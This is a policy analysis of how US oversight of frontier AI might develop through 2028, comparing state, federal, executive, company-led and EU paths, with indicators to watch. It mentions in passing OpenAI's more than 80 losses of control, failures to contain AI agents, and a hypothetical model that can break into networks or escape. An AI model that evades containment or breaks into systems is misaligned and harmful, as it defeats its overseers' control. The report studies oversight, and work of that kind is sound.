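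Trump is the main obstacle to a federal floor for AI safety, because he could veto it. By Hashim's count, Democrats may hold as many as 261 House seats. They would then need 29 Republicans to reach the 290 House votes required for an override, and at least 11 Republicans in the Senate. An override is therefore more likely to fail in the Senate. A floor could pass before 2029 if a severe accident won over those Republicans, or if Trump chose to sign it rather than lose an override. Otherwise it will probably have to wait for his successor.

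Many groups want federal AI safety rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and minimum requirements that preserve stronger state laws. Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or build on it, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

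### The company-led path

Company promises would become the main form of oversight only if the other American paths stalled. For example, a court might strike down the main duties that states impose on developers, and Trump might veto a federal bill. The large developers, worried about another embarrassing break-in, could then agree to host independent evaluators and publish audit results on a common scale. Their insurers would charge less to companies with good results.

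Insurers first need a way to price the risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government make them estimate the cost of severe AI events, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would help them judge the size of a loss, but a premium also depends on its probability. A $50 billion loss has an expected cost of $50 million a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and $500 million if the chance is 1 in 100. Nobody has the records to determine which probability is right.

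The main weakness of this path is that companies can withdraw or weaken their promises, and legal advice may now encourage them to. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and attorneys general. This is sensible for any one company, but if they all follow the advice, frameworks could become vaguer.

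Opponents of heavy regulation would prefer private checks to a new agency, but few leading developers now argue that such checks are enough on their own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, wants a law requiring evaluators inside every frontier company.

### The foreign-rules path

In this scenario, Washington stays divided while the European Commission uses its new enforcement powers. In 2027, the Commission orders a developer to improve its safeguards, and the developer applies the change worldwide. Other governments copy the European rules, and the US-China channel starts to carry real warnings about incidents.

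In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterms could bring closer ties to Europe, which would make such rules easier to enforce. French President Emmanuel Macron and the UN secretary-general want more international oversight, but hardly anyone seems to expect it to become the main check on American companies before 2029.

This path's main weakness is that the federal government can block foreign inspectors from a closed model. Foreign testers also have safety problems. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the organizations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to LawAI (2026).

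### Who would do the work by the end of 2028

The entries below are projections that assume each path has succeeded.

| Path | Setting standards | Seeing what developers do | Verifying claims | Ordering corrections | Responding to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-led | California and New York | Offices in three states | Private auditors | Attorneys general; California in an emergency | State emergency offices |
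| Executive | National Security Agency (NSA), in secret | NSA and CAISI, if companies cooperate | The same agencies | Commerce, by export letter | Federal security agencies |
| Federal ceiling | Commerce | Commerce | Licensed private auditors | Commerce | Commerce |
| Federal floor | A federal agency; states can add more | Federal and state offices | Outside auditors | A federal agency; states with their own powers | Federal and state offices |
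| Company-led | Developers and private standards bodies | Evaluators inside the companies | The same evaluators | Company executives | Companies, which warn one another |
| Foreign-rules | European Commission | Its AI Office | AI Office; British testers by agreement | The Commission, in Europe only | Each government for its own systems |

### A dangerous model two weeks before launch

Suppose one of the largest developers, based in California, plans to launch a closed model on 1 September 2028. On 18 August its testers find that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. The company has promised the model to customers and would like to keep the launch date.

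| Path | Who learns before launch | Who can stop the launch | How fast | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-led, with the 2026 laws | Nobody outside the company has to | The company; a court, if an attorney general sues | Weeks, at best | Breach of the company's framework, or older consumer law |
| State-led, with the powers California's experts want | An independent tester and the state | California | Days | New state safety standards |
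| Executive | NSA and CAISI, if the company takes part | Commerce | Hours | Export law, which may not fit |
| Federal ceiling | The company's licensed auditor, and perhaps Commerce | Commerce | Days, or hours if there is no time for notice | The new statute, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Federal floor | Outside testers and a federal agency | The agency, and perhaps California | Hours or days | Federal and state law |
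| Company-led | Executives and any evaluators in the building | Executives | The same day | None needed |
| Foreign-rules | The AI Office, at about the time of launch; perhaps British testers earlier | The Commission, in Europe only | Weeks or months | The EU's AI Act |

The 2026 state laws handle this case badly because they don't treat a test result as an incident when nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone. The developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment only when it releases the model. If it launches the model against its own framework, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million afterward.

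California's proposed shutdown power might not help either, because CalMatters described it as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry, and this model is working as designed. The experts' other proposals would help more. Independent testers could find the problem before August if they tested the model during development, as the Governor of California described, and the state's baseline standards would give officials a rule to enforce.

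On the executive path, a full 30-day review that started on 18 August would end on 17 September, 16 days after the planned launch. The company could decline to wait, and Commerce could then send it a letter barring access by foreigners, as it did to Anthropic. But by 2028 the company might be able to check its users' nationality and launch to Americans only.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. It would be hard to decide whether a high test score shows such a risk, because a developer that adds filters to block most attacks can argue that no disaster is impending. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the California and federal proposals in general because they assume that someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe but do not define the evidence that would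 trigger a shutdown. The law Hashim expects, which would require approval before launch, would avoid this problem because the company would have to show that its model was safe enough.

### The same model, used only inside the company

If the developer cancels the launch and gives the model to its own engineers instead, several overseers lose their powers over it, even though the model could still escape or be stolen.

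| Path | What changes |
|---|---|
| State-led, with the 2026 laws | No public report; California gets a confidential summary at the next quarterly deadline |
| State-led, with the proposed powers | Little, because testing covers development too |
| Executive | No release to trigger a review; an export letter reaches only foreign staff |
| Federal ceiling | Little on paper, though an imminent catastrophe may be harder to prove |
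| Federal floor | Depends on whether the final text covers internal use; states can fill the gap |
| Company-led | The same executives decide, with less pressure from customers |
| Foreign-rules | The Commission probably loses its power, because the model isn't on the European market |

Of the American paths, the executive one changes most. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch its models off for everyone to comply with a government letter, because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. An employer knows its employees' nationalities, so it could obey a similar letter by cutting off only its foreign staff.

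California officials, by contrast, would be entitled to reports on internal use that the public would not see, because the California Legislature's text of SB 53 exempts those reports from public-records requests. The state could learn of the danger up to three months late and have no power to act on it.

A law that focuses on model releases therefore misses much of the risk, including accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which involved experimental models. The FRONTIER Act is stronger here because its emergency orders can cover training and internal use.

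### How the paths combine and turn into one another

Several paths already operate together. For the same model, a developer can publish a framework for California, give the NSA early access, invite evaluators into its offices and answer questions from EU regulators. Company commitments and foreign rules can coexist with nearly any American system. Federal minimum standards can also coexist with state laws, because states can still require more.

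A federal ceiling would end the state-led path for the subjects it covers, though states could still act on others, such as child safety. The FRONTIER Act would also narrow the executive path, but the executive branch could still use export law.

Rules often begin on one path and move to another. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and California then made them compulsory. Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a federal bill in June 2026 that took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to Bullock. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state laws, Roll Call reported. Improvements that states make to their laws in 2027 may therefore be copied into the next federal draft, even if Congress later overrides the state laws.

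Congress can also combine a ceiling with an exception. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but let California, which had acted first, apply for waivers. Other states later gained the right to copy California's standards. A similar clause for frontier AI could limit companies to two sets of rules and leave one state free to experiment. But Congress and Trump revoked several of California's waivers in 2025, and the federal government could withdraw an AI exception too.

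Developers could also return to governing themselves in practice if Congress passed a ceiling and Commerce then failed to enforce it, but this time states would be unable to step in.

### A severe incident

The 2026 break-ins are the best evidence of how politicians respond to an AI accident. Two days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, amid alarm over the incidents, Newsom revived the idea of a shutdown power, which he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

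Yet at the end of that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress and Trump as unlikely to act before the midterms, and they didn't. The incidents led to proposals within days or weeks, but not to a new federal law.

An accident that killed people or shut down a hospital network would probably do more to change oversight. The executive branch would move first because it can act within hours, and Congress would then feel pressure to supply a better legal basis. This sequence makes a statute more likely but also raises the chance that it is hurried, so the drafts that exist when the accident happens will matter a great deal.

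The effect also depends on which model caused the harm. If it was a closed American model, officials could have it switched off and blame the developer. If the NSA had reviewed and cleared the model, the voluntary framework would lose credibility. An open model would be harder to deal with because copies would keep running, and lawmakers might conclude that they need the power to stop such models before release.

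A worse incident than the one at Hugging Face is plausible by 2029 because the models are improving quickly. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire cites two studies that found capabilities doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would double six times in the two years to the end of 2028, a 64-fold increase. Rules designed around the 2026 models could be badly out of date by then, although an increase of that size doesn't make accidents 64 times as bad.

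### A court ruling against a state law

The effect of a court defeat for SB 53 would depend on which court ruled and why. The federal appeals court that covers California has no authority over New York or Illinois. If it struck down California's duty to publish risk assessments, New York could still enforce its own version, and a developer selling nationwide would still have to publish the same material. Only a Supreme Court ruling, or losses in several courts, would end the disclosure standard nationally.

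A ruling that SB 53 burdens trade between states would shift the issue to Congress, which has the power to regulate that trade. A ruling that the law compels speech would be worse for supporters of disclosure, because the First Amendment also limits Congress, and a federal law requiring the same public assessments could fail for the same reason. Congress would then have to rely more on confidential reports and inspections, and the public would learn less.

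Courts could also strike down Trump's order against state laws. State of AI, an annual report on the industry, predicted that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He issued a milder order in December 2025, and the Supreme Court hadn't ruled on it by July 2026. A ruling against the order would make state legislators less afraid of federal threats, but it wouldn't give developers any new duties.

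### A new president in January 2029

A new president takes office on 20 January 2029 and could revoke the voluntary framework and the order against state laws that day. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 election. If he is right, candidates will have to say what they would replace these policies with. Newsom is widely expected to run, and as president he could support a federal floor based on California's rules. A president who wanted fewer rules could instead stop the reviews and leave the regulation of developers to the states.

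A change of president would affect some paths more than others. State laws and European rules don't depend on who is president. A federal statute would remain in force too, but a new Secretary of Commerce could use its emergency powers far more or far less often. The executive path would be the easiest to reverse, apart from its export-control powers.

Regulations that Commerce issued late in Trump's term would be at risk even if the statute behind them were safe from repeal. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules that agencies finished in roughly the last months of the previous Congress. This takes simple majorities and the president's signature. The cutoff usually falls in the summer of the election year. If Congress passed a frontier AI law in December 2027 and Commerce missed its June 2028 deadline by a few months, a new Congress and president could cancel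 the first federal rules for AI auditors.

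## Which signs would show which path the country is on?

The most useful sign in 2027 would be a vote in Congress on a frontier AI bill with a preemption clause. Congress is unlikely to hold such a vote unless the bill has a real chance of becoming law, and the clause would show whether states could still set stricter rules. For the other paths, the best signs are acts that penalize or restrict someone, such as a first fine under California's SB 53 or another export-control letter. Hearings, pledges and new bills are less useful signs because they would happen on almost any path, though they will get more news coverage.

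### How much one event should count

An event is informative if it is much more likely on one path than on another. For example, if a reader thinks the statute path and the executive path are equally likely, Senate Commerce Committee approval of a frontier AI bill before the end of July 2027 would be a reason to think the statute path is more likely.

The numbers in this example are invented. The vote has a probability of 0.6 on the statute path and 0.2 on the executive path, where it can still happen because committees also approve bills that later die. The vote is three times as likely on the statute path (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3), so seeing it multiplies the starting odds of that path by three. Even odds become three to one, or 75 percent. Odds of one to four, or 20 percent, become three to four, or about 43 percent.

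If July ends without a vote, even odds on the statute path fall to one to two, or about 33 percent, because the chance of no vote is 0.4 on that path and 0.8 on the executive path.

A hearing with AI executives is much less informative. Representative Greg Casar said within days of the midterms that AI executives should testify under oath, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). If the chance of a hearing is 95 percent on the statute path and 90 percent on the executive path, then a hearing raises the probability of the statute path only from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

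This method goes wrong if a reader counts the same news twice. Once a committee has approved a bill, praise from its sponsors adds almost no new evidence. The paths can also overlap, so an export-control letter in May doesn't rule out a statute in December, and might help one pass. It is safer to compare two claims that can't both be true, such as "there will be a federal law by the end of 2028" and "there won't".

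### Fourteen indicators

| Indicator | Where to look | Date or window | Path it favors | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approves a frontier AI bill | Congress's bill-tracking site | January to July 2027 | Statute | A law before 2028 is less likely |
| Preemption clause in that bill | The bill's text | When the committee votes | Ceiling if it bars stricter state rules; floor if it protects them | Courts may have to decide which state rules survive |
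| Formal veto threat | White House budget office | Usually just before a floor vote | Executive or state-led | Trump may be willing to bargain |
| First penalty under SB 53 | California attorney general's announcements | No fixed date | State-led | By late 2027, the law looks weakly enforced |
| California's first incident summary | State register of agency reports | Due 1 January 2027 | State-led, if it has useful detail | A delay of months suggests a shortage of staff |
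| New York and Illinois apply their laws | Illinois's list of developers; New York's regulations | From 1 January 2027 | State-led | Means little in March, more by December |
| Ruling on a frontier safety law | Court records | No fixed date | State-led if the law survives; otherwise statute or company-led | State laws stay in force |
| Federal framework published or used again | White House; companies' launch announcements | No fixed date | Executive | Means little, because officials may act in secret |
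| Another export-control letter | Company statements | Any time | Executive | Means little, because a threat may be enough |
| More money and staff for CAISI | President's budget request; spending laws | Request due 1 February 2027; fiscal year starts 1 October | Executive or statute | Federal testing stays small |
| First EU penalty for a frontier developer | European Commission announcements | Possible now; older models must comply by 2 August 2027 | Foreign-rules | The Commission may be relying on cooperation |
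| Enough qualified auditors | Auditing standards; developers' announcements | By the end of 2027 | State-led | Illinois may postpone its audits |
| Company keeps a promise while a rival gains | Evaluators' reports | After a rival's major launch | Company-led | A broken promise strengthens the case for a law |
| California strengthens SB 53 | Legislature's website | Bills normally pass by mid-September 2027 | State-led | The gap in incident reporting remains |

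The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, lists the due date of the first incident summary. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 gives the start date for Illinois, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the one for New York.

### Reading the signs from Congress

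The preemption clause may appear in a bill that isn't about frontier AI. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal online-safety laws. The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks. A similar deal in 2027 could put the clause in a bill about children or in the annual defense bill.

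If the clause would stop Illinois from requiring a tougher audit than the federal one, the bill sets a ceiling on audit rules, wherever the clause appears and even if sponsors call the bill a national minimum. The bill may treat incident reports or whistleblowers differently, so it helps to check each separately.

Some AI bills could pass without changing who oversees frontier models. Senator Chuck Schumer has named consumers' energy costs from data centers as a priority for 2027, but a law on those costs would be almost no evidence that the country is on the statute path. Representative Lori Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and for clearer liability when AI systems cause harm. Of these measures, only independent evaluation would provide a check before anyone gets hurt.

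Trump's informal remarks are also weak evidence, because he has repeatedly dismissed mandatory AI rules. A formal policy statement on a particular bill is better evidence. In these statements, the administration sometimes warns that the president would veto a bill, and sometimes only that his advisers would recommend a veto, which leaves him room to sign. A statement of support would be even more informative, because fewer people expect one.

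### Reading the signs from the states

California's first incident summary could easily mislead people. SB 53 requires the information to be anonymized and combined, so readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). The summary goes to the legislature and the governor. Anyone can check whether it has arrived, because the state register has columns for a filing date and a link.

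A count of zero incidents in the summary would mostly reflect SB 53's definition of an incident, which legislators narrowed before the law passed, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. It would not mean that 2026 was a safe year, given OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control.

A large number of reports would also need careful interpretation. Both developers and members of the public can file reports, according to the copy of SB 53 on the legal site CounselStack, and the office may review those from the public too. A rising count could mean more accidents, better reporting or more public interest. The most useful summary would separate developers' reports from everyone else's and break the incidents down by type.

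The easiest sign to check in Illinois is which large developers have filed disclosure statements, because the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed requires the emergency agency to publish a list of those that have. If a well-known developer is still missing from the list in the spring, the next sign is whether the state acts. The fine of $1,000 a day comes to only $365,000 a year, but collecting it would show that Illinois is willing to pursue a large company.

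A better sign would be New York's new office requiring companies to report dangerous incidents that hurt nobody. This would be strong evidence for the state-led path because the office could choose to leave the law as it is.

If California won its lawsuit against OpenAI, that would help the state-led path less than it might seem, because the case relies on older laws. A fine for breaking a safety framework would show more directly that SB 53 works, as would a settlement in which a company admitted breaking its framework and let an outsider check the fixes.

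If California's emergency office accepted a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, that would be a sign of the statute path only if the rule came from a new law. The office may also accept federal guidance, so it could use a federal standard even if Congress passed nothing.

### Auditors, companies and Europe

Illinois needs qualified auditors before January 2028. Signs in 2027 that it will have them would be a published auditing standard for frontier AI, accounting firms hiring safety specialists, and developers naming their auditors. A bill in Illinois to postpone the audits would suggest that it won't. An early draft of California's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing profession time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

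Audit reports may not appear until well after 1 January 2028. The Illinois text requires developers to hire an auditor every year from that date but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that hired one late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029. A lack of reports in spring 2028 would therefore mean little, but a developer that still had no auditor by December would be a serious warning sign.

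Two state reports could provide better evidence. New York's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2028. Illinois's is due by 1 January 2029, after the presidential election of 7 November 2028. Both must include any changes to the law that officials recommend, so they could show what the people running these programs think is missing.

One sign of the company-led path would be Anthropic keeping its promise to wait 14 days before using new models for research, especially if a rival has just released a stronger model. METR's staff inside the company may be able to see whether it waits. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar wait and let outsiders check it, that would be even stronger evidence. Anthropic's next training run is a poor test, because starting it in January 2027 would only show that the company kept to the schedule it announced in November.

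A European Commission fine for late paperwork would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but American users might notice no difference. An order to improve a model's safeguards would be more revealing, because if the developer made the change in the United States too, Europe would in practice be setting rules for Americans.

More money for CAISI fits both the executive path and the statute path, so its purpose matters too. Funding for secret tests under the voluntary framework would suggest the executive path, while funding for an office to license auditors would suggest a statute. The president's budget request is often late, and Congress decides what the center gets.

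### Signs that mislead

The number of bills introduced is the easiest sign to count and among the least useful. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that by September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. The Republican-led Congress still declined to restrict AI development. Members will reintroduce many of those bills in January under new numbers, so a wave of bills then may include few new proposals.

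A new group of legislators would be a much better sign that Congress will act on AI safety if it had the power to approve bills. Newsweek reported in December that two Democrats and a Republican were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus helps its members agree on ideas but can't send a bill to the House floor. The joint committee of both chambers that Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology could approve bills, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee for AI modeled on it.

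A state law taking effect is also weak evidence, because the New York and Illinois laws start in January whether or not either state is ready to enforce them. More useful evidence comes later, when officials question a developer's framework, write a regulation or go to court. A year without fines could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking, and telling which requires evidence of inspections or investigations.

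A company's pledge deserves more weight if it has a deadline, requires the company to give something up, and lets outsiders confirm that the company kept it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and anyone could see later which ones hadn't. Outsiders can't check a promise to "take safety seriously" in that way.

Share prices don't help much either. Technology stocks fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development. But they also doubted that the huge spending on AI would pay off, so the fall can't show how likely they thought a new law was.

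### Detecting decisions made in secret

The executive path is hard to see because the government can use it without publishing anything. An official can send one company a private letter or just ask it to wait, and the company may never mention it.

A year without visible action is weaker evidence when many actions stay hidden, as a second invented example shows. Suppose officials have a 90 percent chance of holding up a model during 2027 on the executive path, and a 30 percent chance on the statute path. If every such action became public, a quiet year would lower the probability of the executive path from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. Now suppose the public hears about only a third of these actions. The chance of a visible action falls to 30 percent on the executive path and 10 percent on the statute path, and a quiet year lowers the probability of the executive path only from 50 percent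 to about 44 percent.

Some traces would remain even if officials published nothing:

- **Delayed launches.** Several companies might give new models to selected partners and then wait about 30 days before a public release. One such launch proves little, because Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 before the framework existed.
- **Lost access abroad.** A model might suddenly become unavailable to foreign users or to Britain's AI Security Institute.
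- **Warnings to investors.** Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe important risks to their business. A new warning about federal approval for releases would suggest that a company takes an informal veto seriously.
- **Answers to Congress.** In October, Democratic committee leaders asked five large companies about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in unintended ways. From January, Democrats will control the committees and can demand documents.
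- **Court filings.** Protect Democracy's lawsuit could force the government to release part of the framework or explain in more detail why it won't.

Each of these signs could have other explanations. A company may delay a launch because it is short of computing power, and lawyers may add a warning to investors as a precaution. Similar delays at three competing companies would be harder to explain in those ways. If the government published the framework and companies kept using it, the executive path would become easier to see and more like ordinary regulation.

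### What to check in 2027, in order

1. **January:** Look for California's incident summary and Illinois's list of developers. Allow a few weeks for delays, and don't treat the laws' start dates as evidence of enforcement.
2. **February and March:** Read the CAISI section of the president's budget request. Find out which AI bills the new committee chairs put first, and whether California legislators have introduced amendments to SB 53.
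3. **April to July:** Watch for committee votes in Congress and read the preemption clause before the press releases. Check early drafts of the defense bill for the same language.
4. **August to October:** See whether the European Commission acts once older models have to comply. Then check what California's legislature passed in September, and what the governor signed over the following month.
5. **November and December:** Check CAISI's actual funding, whether large developers have named auditors for Illinois, and the final text of the defense bill.

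Each major model launch during the year is a chance to look for traces of a secret federal review. After a serious accident, the first thing to find out would instead be who stopped the model, how quickly, and under what legal power.
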